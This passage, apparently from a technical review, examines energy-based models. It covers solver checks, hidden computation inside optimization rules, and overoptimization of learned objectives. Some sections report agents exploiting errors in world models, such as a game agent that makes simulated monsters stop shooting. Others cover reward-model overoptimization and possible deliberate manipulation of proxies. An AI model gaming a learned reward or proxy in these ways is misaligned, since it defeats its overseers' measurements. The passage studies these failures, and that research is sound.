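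Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly used the design without retesting these claims. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same procedure to choose among candidates and adds the option of stopping early. *An iterative energy-based multimodal transformer for joint retrieval of wheat soil moisture* (2026) applies a similar model to satellite data on wheat fields. On that dataset, eight solver steps gave both the lowest final energy and the best average fit. Neither paper repeats the language experiments, and there seems to be no independent replication of them so far.

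### Five checks on a solver

A designer can test whether a system's answers come from its objective or from how the solver tries to minimize it. The worked example, in which the objective's minimum is at 4 but the right answer is 3, shows what each check can detect.

| Check | Result in the worked example | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Run longer | The answer drifts from 3 to 4 | A stable answer can be wrong |
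| Restart elsewhere | Two steps from 8 give 5 instead of 3 | All the starts may miss the same valley |
| Swap the solver | Newton's method gives 4 | Both solvers may share a blind spot |
| Edit the objective | The answer moves to the wrong place (see below) | Other edits may fail |
| Compare with an exact answer | The minimum is 4 and the right answer is 3 | Larger problems may behave differently |

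A system can also pass the restart test while giving the wrong answer. If the solver runs to convergence, it reaches the same wrong answer, 4, from starting points 0 and 8.

Suppose an engineer edits the objective by adding a second energy, (y − 6)²/2, for a new requirement. The combined slope is 2y − 10, so the solver goes to 5 in one step and stays there. Someone who assumed that the first energy had its minimum at 3 would have expected a compromise at 4.5. An energy that gives perfect answers alone can therefore give wrong ones when combined with another, which weakens the case for mixing learned energies at test time.

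Tests could also combine objectives in ways other than summing them. Dai and Du use −log(exp(−E_A) + exp(−E_B)), which expresses that an answer should satisfy at least one of two requirements, rather than both, as a sum does. A tester who knows which answers satisfy each requirement can easily check the solver's answers to the combined objective. In a hand-built model, the expected change can be exact. In the earlier outbreak example, a solver has failed if it returns anything other than 74% for tuberculosis.

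### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, turned the restart check into a measurement. They call a system path independent if, for a given input, it settles into the same behavior from any starting state. For example, repeating x ← (x + 1)/2 is path independent because x approaches 1 from any starting value, whereas the result of repeating x ← x + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

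To compute the Asymptotic Alignment score, a tester solves two different problems from the usual starting state, then solves each again starting from the other's solution. The score is the average cosine similarity between each problem's old and new solutions, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so answers of 3 and 5 in the one-dimensional example would score 1. This matters less in a state with thousands of components, but a careful tester would also measure distance.

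Anil and colleagues trained equilibrium models on small mazes and short strings of bits, then tested them on larger mazes and longer strings. They also searched for the starting states that would most worsen the models' results.

| Network and task | Score | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst starts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent, mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Path independent, mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
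| Path dependent, bit strings | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| Path independent, bit strings | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

The path-dependent maze network would look fairly good to anyone who tested it only from its usual start.

To test whether path independence improves results, they retrained 12 networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of steps, raised both the path-independence scores and the accuracy. Penalizing agreement between runs lowered both. Energy-Based Transformers use similar techniques, and removing the random variation in the number of steps eliminated their gain from extra steps, so results from two quite different designs suggest that these techniques help.

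Path independence doesn't require the solver to settle at one point. In one maze network, two solvers ended in different repeating cycles, yet both were more than 99.9% accurate. A large residual therefore doesn't prove that the answer is bad, at least in equilibrium models, where a final layer computes the answer from the state.

The score can also flag individual answers as doubtful when the correct answers are unknown. On the bit strings, runs from different starting points agreed more often when the answer was correct. Anil and colleagues found this in models that already performed well on familiar problems. That condition matters because a network that ignores its input and always returns the same output is also perfectly path independent.

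### Convergence diagnostics for MCMC

With a sampler, runs should differ from moment to moment, so a tester has to compare distributions. The most common diagnostic, R-hat, goes back to work by Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin in 1992. It runs several chains from widely separated starts and compares the variance of the chains' averages, V, with the average variance inside each chain, W. For long chains it is approximately

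R-hat = √(1 + V/W).

If every chain explores the same distribution, their averages are similar and R-hat is close to 1. A common rule is to treat any value above 1.01 as a warning.

In the earlier example of the precise blood test, walks could not cross between the valleys near 1.41 and −1.41. The variance inside each valley is about 0.00125. With one chain in each valley, V ≈ 4, so R-hat is above 50 and clearly shows the failure. If both chains start on the positive side, R-hat is close to 1 even though the walks have missed the other valley.

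Agreement between chains also doesn't show that a learned energy describes the data. To test that, one can compare the energy of real examples with the energy of samples from very long chains. Nijkamp and colleagues found a large gap between the two. Chains as short as those in training would hide this gap, because training quickly balances the energies of real examples and short-chain samples, whether or not the chains have converged.

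### Simulation-based calibration

Comparing a solver with an exact posterior works only on problems small enough to solve exactly. Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues described in 2018, avoids the need for an exact answer by making up problems from the model itself:

1. Draw a hidden value from the prior.
2. Simulate an observation from that value.
3. Give the solver only the observation, and have it draw, say, 99 values from the posterior.
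4. Record where the true hidden value ranks among them, and repeat many times.

Given the observation, the true value is a draw from the posterior, so if the solver is correct, all 100 possible ranks are equally likely. In the hormone example, suppose a solver finds the right mean but reports half the correct standard deviation. The true value would then fall outside its 90% interval about 41% of the time instead of 10%, and the lowest and highest ranks would occur too often.

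A solver that ignores the observation and draws from the prior still produces uniform ranks, so it can pass without being useful. The method tests the solver only against the model, so it can't detect an inaccurate model, such as one that understates a blood test's error.

This check is hard to apply to a learned energy because it requires simulating problems from the model, and an energy usually has no simulator other than the kind of sampler being tested. An energy trained only to predict answers from inputs also doesn't define how likely the inputs are. A tester could use real inputs with known answers instead, but that measures the energy and the solver together, so the tester can't tell which one is at fault.

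### Accuracy checks as safety checks

All of these methods are meant to check whether answers are accurate or computations have converged. Nobody appears to have validated any of them as a safety test, which would require showing that systems that pass behave more safely than those that fail.

If a system fails when it runs longer or uses another solver, a safety auditor can't predict its behavior from its energy function alone and has to examine that function together with the exact solver, starting point and number of steps. An engineer who later doubles the number of steps has changed the system, even if the weights are the same.

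Passing these checks has less value, because a solver that faithfully minimizes a harmful objective also passes them. It gives the same answer from every start, with every method, however long it runs. The checks also cover only the inputs and starts that someone tried. One way to validate them would be to train models with deliberately planted faults, some in the energy and some in its fit to the solver, and test which faults the checks detect on inputs unlike the training data.

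## How much computation can hide inside a fixed optimization rule?

Gradient descent applies the same one-line rule to every problem. A system built around such a solver can still do complex things, because evaluating the objective can involve a computation of any size.

### Any network as one gradient step

Dai and Du turned an ordinary network f into an energy-based model with the energy E(y) = ‖y − f(x)‖². Its gradient with respect to the answer y is 2(y − f(x)), so one step of size ½ from any starting point gives

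y − ½ × 2(y − f(x)) = f(x).

If f(x) is 7, a solver that starts at 0 computes a slope of −14 and moves up by 7, reaching 7. A solver that starts at 100 computes a slope of 186 and moves down by 93, also reaching 7.

Anyone can therefore present a chess network or a language model as energy minimization without changing its outputs. The result would also do well on the convergence checks described earlier, since further steps leave the answer unchanged, every starting point leads to the same answer, and Newton's method gives it too. Adding a second energy, (y − 6)², moves the answer from 7 to 6.5, as expected. These tests don't show how f arrives at 7.

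*Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, a short AI alignment post by Cinera Verinia, argues that real systems search only some of the time and toward local goals, such as planning a trip from London to Edinburgh. A reply to the post makes this point too, observing that any input-output mapping can be recast as a search for the minimum of some internal energy. It proposes testing instead whether people predict an agent's new strategies better by assuming that it is deliberately maximizing something than by extrapolating from its past actions. That test concerns behavior, whereas *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by its internal structure. Writing f as an energy changes neither the system's behavior nor its internal structure, so it does not make the system an optimizer by either standard.

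In practice, f may not be visible inside the energy. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) points out that any network can serve as an energy function, from two layers up to a full transformer. A designer who has only the trained weights might not notice that the energy first computes an answer and then measures the distance to it.

### One gradient step as a learning algorithm

In the example above, f does all the work before the solver moves. A harder case is one in which the gradient step itself has to carry information. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, studied this with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a method that trains a network's starting weights so that it can adapt to a new task from a few examples. At test time, MAML updates the weights θ by ordinary gradient descent, as in test-time training:

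θ′ = θ − α∇_θ (1/K) Σ ℓ(y_k, f(x_k; θ)).

Here the K pairs (x_k, y_k) are the examples, ℓ is the error measure and α is the step size. The prediction for a new input x* is f(x*; θ′).

Finn and Levine proved that, with a deep enough network and suitable starting weights, a single gradient step can approximate any continuous function of the examples and the new input (over a bounded range), provided that the function ignores the order of the examples. Such a system can therefore do more than curve fitting. For instance, it can approximate a function that fits the examples correctly and then outputs the opposite answer.

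The obstacle in the proof is that one gradient step changes a weight matrix by only a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors, which can't store much. Finn and Levine get around this by placing N matrices in a row, whose product can change by a matrix of rank N. For a single example (x, y), they choose the starting weights so that after the step, part of the network's internal vector for x* equals

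−α Σ A_i e(y) k_i(x, x*),

where the sum runs over the N matrices. In their simplest version, they divide the possible pairs (x, x*) into cells, and k_i is 1 if the pair falls in cell i and 0 otherwise. The vector A_i e(y) encodes both the cell number and the label y. The sum therefore contains everything there is to know about the example and the new input, up to the size of the cells.

An output network then reads this vector and computes the answer. Before the gradient step, the vector is zero, and the output network only passes label information backward through the gradient. After the step, the vector is nonzero, which switches the output network to a different function. The gradient step only supplies the data, and the output network can be built to run any program. The construction works even if the gradient points in a direction that makes the predictions worse.

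The proof needs an error measure whose gradient reveals the label. Squared error and cross-entropy qualify, but absolute error doesn't, because at a prediction of 0 the labels 2 and 5 produce the same slope. The proof also needs many layers. If x and x* each have ten cells, the 100 pairs require 100 matrices. With ten-dimensional inputs and ten cells per dimension, the number of matrices rises to 10^20. Finn and Levine call this proof inefficient and expect that a much better one exists.

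The networks trained in the experiments behaved much more like ordinary learners. On a task of fitting sine waves, a network trained with five gradient steps kept improving when it took more. On handwritten characters, taking 100 steps did not reduce accuracy. The sine-wave network also did better than two learners without a built-in gradient step when the waves had larger amplitudes and different phases from those in training. In these small experiments, the choice of solver seems to have influenced which strategies training found, even though in principle it excluded almost none.

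### Gradient descent as an interpreter

Finn and Levine's result covers one step. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, considered training over many steps. They proved that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, then a network of polynomial size can learn the same class about as accurately, using stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

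Abbe and Sandon encode the original algorithm in the network's starting weights, so that the weight updates emulate it. The construction doesn't depend on which function in the class the network will have to learn. They acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to replace an algorithm with such a network. Random starting weights, which most people use, aren't guaranteed to produce this emulation.

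They also found a change to the solver that limits what a network can learn. If each step averages the gradient over a large number of examples and adds a moderate amount of noise, no polynomial-size network can learn parities in polynomially many steps, whatever its starting weights. A parity function multiplies together a hidden subset of n inputs, each +1 or −1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all input combinations, so a nearly correct guess at the subset predicts no better than a bad one. For 50 inputs, the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen parities is 2^−50, or about 10^−15. The averaged gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and the noise hides the difference.

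This is an important exception to the idea that a clever objective can compensate for any solver. It limits how much the solver can find out about an unknown task. But an energy-based model receives its input x directly, and noise in the solver doesn't stop the energy network from performing a long computation on x.

### A search encoded in shipping costs

The objectives so far contained neural networks. A program can also hide in an objective made up entirely of readable numbers.

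A linear program is the problem of minimizing a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, solves it by moving from corner to corner of the region the inequalities allow. Disser and Skutella (2013), in *The Simplex Algorithm is NP-mighty*, proved that the sequence of corners can encode the solution to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Many of these problems have no known fast algorithm.

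The example is Partition, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The construction is easiest to follow for a related method, the successive shortest path algorithm. It ships goods through a network one unit at a time, always along the cheapest route still available, and can cancel part of an earlier shipment to make room for a new one.

Disser and Skutella start with a single link and wrap layers around it, one for each number in the list. Each layer has cheap and expensive links and doubles the number of rounds the algorithm needs. The goods use the layer's cheap links in the first half of those rounds and its expensive links in the second. During the second half, the algorithm also undoes the earlier shipments through the network inside the layer. With the right prices, the cheapest route in round j costs j, so the algorithm counts through every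 pattern of cheap and expensive layers.

The link costs then encode the list of numbers. Raising the cost of layer i's low-cost links and lowering the cost of its high-cost links adds the number a_i to the route's cost in some rounds and subtracts it in others. For the list 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, the algorithm goes through every way of dividing the numbers into a group that is added and a group that is subtracted.

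| Round | Signed sum | Route cost | Route cost in a copy with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1 | −0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.01 − 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.02 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| 3 | −0.01 − 0.02 + 0.03 = 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | −0.01 + 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.02 | 4.98 | 5.02 |
| 6 | 0.01 − 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.04 | 5.96 | 6.04 |
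| 7 | −0.01 − 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.06 | 6.94 | 7.06 |

To detect a sum of zero, Disser and Skutella run the two copies side by side and connect them with a bridge. If the sum is zero, the copies tie, and a tiny adjustment to the innermost costs makes crossing the bridge cheapest. Otherwise, one copy has a cheaper route than any that crosses the bridge. Goods therefore cross the bridge at some point if and only if the list can be split evenly, as this one can (0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03).

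The solver's code contains nothing about Partition. Anyone can read all the costs in the network, but predicting whether the algorithm will ever use the bridge is as hard as solving Partition. It is also NP-hard to predict whether the simplex method will ever bring a given variable into its working solution. *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2014) extends the result to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

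*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018) shows a similar result for a very simple learning system whose weights change after each data point. One can encode a circuit in a sequence of data points so that the updates evaluate it, with a constant number of updates per logic gate.

The shipping example takes 2^n rounds for a list of n numbers, so a list of 60 would need about 10^18. Someone also has to design the costs on purpose. The hidden search depends on the path the rule takes to the optimum, so a designer can avoid it by switching methods. Some other methods solve every linear program in polynomial time, and they would find an optimal solution here without enumerating the ways to split the list.

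### Where gradient descent stops

For gradient descent on a general smooth function, switching solvers may not help, because the problem itself can be hard. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to find any point where gradient descent on a bounded region would stop. This is a much weaker requirement than finding the lowest point. A stopping point always exists, and taking a single step is enough to check one.

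"The Complexity of Gradient Descent" proves that finding a point where gradient descent stops is as hard as any problem that belongs to both PLS and PPAD. PLS covers problems that a solver can attack by making one local improvement after another. PPAD covers problems equivalent to finding a fixed point that a theorem guarantees to exist, including finding many equilibria in game theory. Any problem in both classes can be translated into a smooth function on a square, so that every stopping point gives a solution. The function is specified by a circuit of arithmetic operations, which encodes the original problem.

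Researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists for this combined class, though nobody has proved it. The problem is also hard only at extreme precision. If the function can fall by at most 1 in total and its slope changes at a rate of at most 1, gradient descent with a step size of 1 lowers the function by at least ε²/2 per step while the slope is at least ε, away from the boundary. It reaches a slope below ε within 2/ε² steps, which is 20,000 steps for ε = 0.01 but about 10^30 for ε = 2^−50. If the function is convex (bowl-shaped), the task is easy even at that precision.

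### Search inside the energy

Most energy-based models run for only a handful of steps, at modest precision, so they can't use constructions that need exponentially many steps. Their computation has to happen mainly inside each evaluation of the energy. Abbe and Sandon cite the result that a network of size about T² can express any yes-or-no function that a computer can calculate in T steps. If such a network replaces f, one gradient step returns the result of the whole calculation.

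Gladstone and colleagues trained their Energy-Based Transformers with two or three solver steps, but each step runs a forward and backward pass through a full transformer. That transformer could fit a small model to its context, as von Oswald's networks do, or represent future moves, as Leela's policy network does. Each visible solver step would then contain another search.

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* describes a system that moves some of the computation into the solver. It treats each step of reasoning as an optimization step that lowers a learned energy function, and it takes more steps on harder problems. People can count and cap these steps, which they can't do for a search inside the network. But the energy function is still a trained network, so the cap limits how many times it runs but doesn't limit what it computes each time.

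None of the theorems above shows that training would produce a hidden search. The weights, prices or data were set by hand, and some of the constructions are far too large or delicate for training to find by chance. Ordinary trained networks, such as the Sokoban players, provide better evidence on that question, and building an energy function around such a network wouldn't remove its plans.

### Restrictions on the objective

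Fixing the solver therefore puts little limit on a system's computation unless people also restrict the objective. The strictest useful restriction is to make the energy quadratic in x and y together, with a single minimum. The best answer is then a linear function of the input. In the original hormone example, for instance, the answer is always half the test reading. With one input and one output, two numbers describe everything such a system can do, so it can't contain a hidden search. But a linear function also can't play chess or translate a sentence.

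Input-convex neural networks, which Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Zico Kolter introduced in 2016, allow more computation. They compute an energy that is convex in the candidate answer, so the solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. To guarantee convexity, the weights on the previous layer's outputs must be nonnegative, and the activation functions must be convex and nondecreasing.

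A convex energy can't be higher halfway between two answers than the average of their energies. When the blood test responded to the square of the hormone level, 1.22 and −1.22 were equally good answers and 0 was a bad one. A convex energy would have to treat 0 as at least as good as those two. The blurred pictures from Energy-Based Transformers may show a similar problem.

But convexity in y doesn't limit how the answer depends on x. The energy (y − f(x))² is convex in y and minimized at y = f(x) for every network f, however complicated. Requiring joint convexity in x and y isn't enough either. For x and y between −1 and 1, the function (y − x²)² + 2x² is jointly convex, and the y that minimizes it is still x². The second term makes the energy convex without changing the answer, because it doesn't involve y. An input-convex energy makes the solver's result predictable from the energy, but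 the energy itself can be just as hard to understand.

A convex optimization layer solves an optimization problem inside a network and outputs the solution. OptNet (Amos and Kolter, 2017) used quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The network learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from examples without being told the rules. Solving these programs exactly takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, which keeps the layers small in practice.

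Small size matters more here than convexity, because a large linear program can run any logic circuit. Let p and q be 0 or 1, and require a third variable z to satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≤ p, z ≤ q, z ≥ p + q − 1.

If p and q are both 1, these inequalities force z to be 1. Otherwise they force it to be 0, so z is "p and q". The equation z = 1 − p gives "not p", and every logic circuit can be built from these two gates. A circuit with a million "and" gates becomes a linear program with four million inequalities and exactly one permitted solution, which any correct solver must return. Convexity lets the solver find that solution efficiently, but the objective and constraints can still encode any program that fits. Earlier layers can also do the computation, since a convex layer that minimizes (y − f(x))² over y just returns f(x).

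In a graphical model, the energy is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables, which restricts how the variables can interact. Suppose three variables can each be +1 or −1, and the energy has terms for single variables and pairs. No choice of weights can then represent parity by giving every combination whose product is +1 a lower energy than every combination whose product is −1. Each term averages to zero over the four combinations whose product is +1 and also over the other four, so the two groups have the same average energy.

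One hidden variable is enough to remove the limit. If all variables are 0 or 1, a choice of the hidden variable h can bring the energy (p + q − 2h − r)² to zero only when r is 1 if exactly one of p and q is 1, and 0 otherwise. When expanded, the energy still contains only terms with one or two variables. Adding more hidden variables allows more complicated rules, until the model can represent a whole circuit and it is hard to tell what it computes. The model of three diagnoses avoids this because it has no unlabeled variables and each of the nine numbers in its table has a medical meaning.

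## What happens when a learned objective is optimized hard?

Restrictions can make an objective easier to understand, but for many tasks nobody can write down a good objective, so people use a network's learned scores instead. Training determines those scores near the training examples but leaves them largely unconstrained farther away, where some are too high and others too low. A solver that searches for the best score will therefore tend to find answers that score better than they should.

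Picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers the network overrates, even among familiar ones. Suppose several candidates are equally good, and the network's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates will be overrated by about 1.5 points, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2 points, even though the network is the same.

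### A small region with a flattering score

Suppose every possible answer lies in one of two regions. The sound region has volume 1 and contains good answers, which the network correctly gives an energy of 0. The spurious region has volume 0.001 and contains bad answers, which the network wrongly gives an energy of −2. A minimizer that finds the global minimum always picks a spurious answer, however small the spurious region is.

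A sampler at temperature T visits each region in proportion to its volume times exp(−E/T), where E is the region's energy. In this example, the sound region has volume 1 and energy 0, and the spurious region has volume 0.001 and energy −2. At temperature 1, the sound region has weight 1 and the spurious region has weight 0.001 × e², or about 0.0074, so the sampler visits the spurious region about 0.7% of the time. At temperature 0.2, the spurious region's weight rises to 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, and the sampler visits it about 96% of the time.

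| Solver | Chance of a spurious answer |
|---|---|
| One random draw | 0.1% |
| Sampler at temperature 1 | 0.7% |
| Lowest energy of 100 random draws | 9.5% |
| Lowest energy of 1,000 random draws | 63% |
| Sampler at temperature 0.2 | 96% |
| Global minimizer | 100% |

These solvers are all explicit and use the same energy, but their failure rates differ by a factor of 1,000. A minimizer's output depends only on how low the energy is, while a sampler's also depends on how many answers have that energy. For half of the samples to fall in the spurious region, its energy must be lower by T × log(1,000), or about 6.9 at temperature 1. Sampling therefore protects against moderate errors in small regions but not against very large errors.

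Sampling can also be riskier than minimizing. If the bad region has volume 1,000 and the network correctly gives it a worse energy of 2, a minimizer picks a good answer, but a sampler at temperature 1 picks a bad one 99% of the time. In practice, bad answers often vastly outnumber good ones. Samplers for language models avoid much of this problem by starting from a model that already produces mostly sensible text.

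### Designs that fool a learned score

The clearest experiments come from offline model-based optimization, which uses a fixed set of past results to design something without testing new designs along the way. The simplest method trains a network to predict a design's performance, then changes the design by gradient ascent on the prediction. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar et al., 2021) compared this method with a more cautious one that the paper introduced. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng et al., 2022) extended the comparison to eight tasks.

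One task is to choose 60 numbers that describe the body of a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, so that it runs as fast as possible. The data give the performance of 25,009 bodies. *Design-Bench* ran 200 steps of gradient ascent from each of the 128 best designs in the data, measured the true performance of all 128 results, and recorded the best one. The table gives averages over eight runs, and higher scores are better. The last two columns show remedies discussed below: an ensemble, which uses the lowest of five networks' predictions, and a conservative model.

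| Task | Best in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Ensemble | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty (another robot body) | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Hopper (5,126 weights of a robot's controller) | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 2.056 |
| DNA sequence of 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.439 |

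On the Ant task, the solver started from the best available designs and made them much worse. Plain gradient ascent did well on other tasks, though, and Trabucco and colleagues found it competitive with more complicated methods on four of the eight. It may have succeeded on the DNA task because the data include about half of all possible sequences, which leaves little of the space unfamiliar to the learned model. The superconductor scores are less certain because the "true" performance came from another learned model.

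Testing 128 designs and keeping the best also hides many failures. In the 2021 paper, plain gradient ascent for the Hopper controller had a best score of 1.035 but a median of 0.092, so someone who could build only one design would probably get a very poor controller. The conservative model's median was 0.375, higher but still far below the best example in the data.

Stopping early can help. Trabucco and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent could produce good designs when stopped after a hand-picked number of steps, but performance soon fell if it continued. Finding the right number requires the true scores, which the designer doesn't have, and the predicted score doesn't show when performance is about to fall.

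### Plans that work only in the model

A world model is a network that predicts the results of an action. A planner can use one to compare sequences of actions before acting. Dai and Du describe this as energy minimization, in which costs and constraints add to a plan's energy and rewards reduce it. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot arm can pass through the corner of a table, a plan that takes that shortcut may have the lowest energy.

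David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported a similar failure in 2018. They trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that made the model's monsters stop shooting, which didn't work in the actual game. Making the model's predictions more random made such tricks harder to find. The agent learned a fixed policy rather than making new plans at test time, but in both cases the search favors actions that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

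Benchmark results on *stable-worldmodel*, a test platform from a group led by Lucas Maes, show a related weakness (Tech Times, 2026). In a task where an agent pushes an object to a target, one system succeeded about 50.8% of the time under normal conditions, 12% when the agent's color changed, and 6% when the background's did. Prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work. These results show that the models fail on unfamiliar images, but not that the planner exploited their errors.

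### When a learned representation supports planning

A planner that works from images also needs an encoder to turn each image into a short list of numbers. If the encoder distorts distances, a plan that looks direct in those numbers may be roundabout in reality. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give conditions under which this doesn't happen. (LeCun has also proposed building guardrail objectives into AI planners.)

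LeJEPA is a method for training an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. Training pulls the encoder's outputs for each pair together and pushes the distribution of all outputs toward a standard Gaussian, which prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same output.

The theory assumes that hidden variables, such as joint angles, produce the images. The variables must be independent, their distribution must stay the same over time, and each one's next value must depend on its current value plus independent noise. The main result also requires the variables to be Gaussian, with each next value equal to ρ times the current one plus noise, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The encoder must output as many numbers as there are hidden variables.

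Under these conditions, the correlation between two views is ρ for a linear function of the hidden variables, ρ² for a purely quadratic one, ρ³ for a cubic one, and so on. If ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training rewards agreement between the views, and any curvature in the encoder's output lowers that agreement. The best possible encoder therefore recovers the hidden variables exactly, except for a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds satisfying the three general assumptions, only those with Gaussian variables have this guarantee.

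Planning with a perfectly trained encoder then produces the same actions and the same objective value as planning with the true variables, provided that rotation doesn't change the objective. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the planner encodes the goal in the same way, but an objective that depends only on the first joint doesn't, because a rotation can mix the joints together. The theorem also assumes that the planner has the true effects of each action, translated into the encoder's coordinates, so it doesn't cover a planner whose predictions are learned.

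To test the theory, they trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. They measured recovery with R², the share of variation that a linear formula explains. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, R² reached 0.95. When the images came from an agent pursuing goals, R² for predicting the encoder's output from the angles never exceeded 0.5. A linear formula could still recover the individual angles from the encoder's output, with an R² of up to 0.80 for one joint and 0.87 for the other, so the encoder had kept much of the information in a distorted form.

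The difference also affected planning. For 30 random pairs of start and goal positions, straight-line plans from the Gaussian-trained encoder had about the same cost as plans made with the true angles, while plans from the encoder trained on goal-directed data had a higher cost. However, the goal-directed data violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the non-Gaussian distribution. It suggests that training only on goal-directed behavior can leave an encoder unfit for planning, even on the same arm.

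For imperfect encoders, the paper bounds the average squared error. An average of 0.01 would still allow an error of about 3.2, several times the usual spread of a variable, in 0.1% of states. Those states could form a spurious region like the one in the example above, and because a planner doesn't choose states at random, it might select them if it searches hard enough.

### Reward models and too much optimization

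Language model developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They can then optimize this learned objective explicitly at test time, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. They can also optimize it during training, by using reinforcement learning to change the language model, so that the deployed model can answer in one pass.

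In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as either method optimizes harder. Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. This model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and check whether the gold score improved too.

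They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original. For keeping the best of n answers, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for the best of n answers, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from keeping the best of n peaks at 1.0 with about 147 answers. It falls to 0.66 at 60,000 answers and would reach zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it also worked at 60,000, which makes it more than a curve fitted after the fact.

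Random errors alone wouldn't cause this decline. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent Gaussian error with the same variance, true quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then tends to overestimate its quality, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

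Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score. Overoptimization therefore doesn't depend on writing the learned score as a separate objective, though doing so may make overoptimization easier to measure.

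More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the data can involve at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p might suit a new question. The best of m Gaussian draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) if the system's KL divergence from the original is at most K. Together these give

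gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

More optimization doesn't help once K exceeds the second term, so the useful optimization budget grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M and raises the square root of log M by about 40%. The bound explains why the gain stops growing, but it doesn't explain why the gain falls.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the exact formula. The results were almost the same for a sampler that favors answers with high proxy scores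 but doesn't always take the top one. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training the language model.

These experiments may also miss the worst failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways in which optimizing a proxy goes wrong and argues that they tend to appear one after another as optimization increases, with deliberate manipulation of the proxy last. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy and that their formulas might break down for models that can.

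### Conservative objectives and ensembles

A conservative objective gives low scores to unfamiliar answers. To train one, Trabucco and colleagues start from designs in the data and run gradient ascent on the current network to find designs it may be overrating. They then adjust the network to lower those designs' scores, raise the scores of real examples, and keep its predictions accurate on the data. In the two-region example, this might raise the spurious region's energy from −2 to 1, so a minimizer would choose a sound answer.

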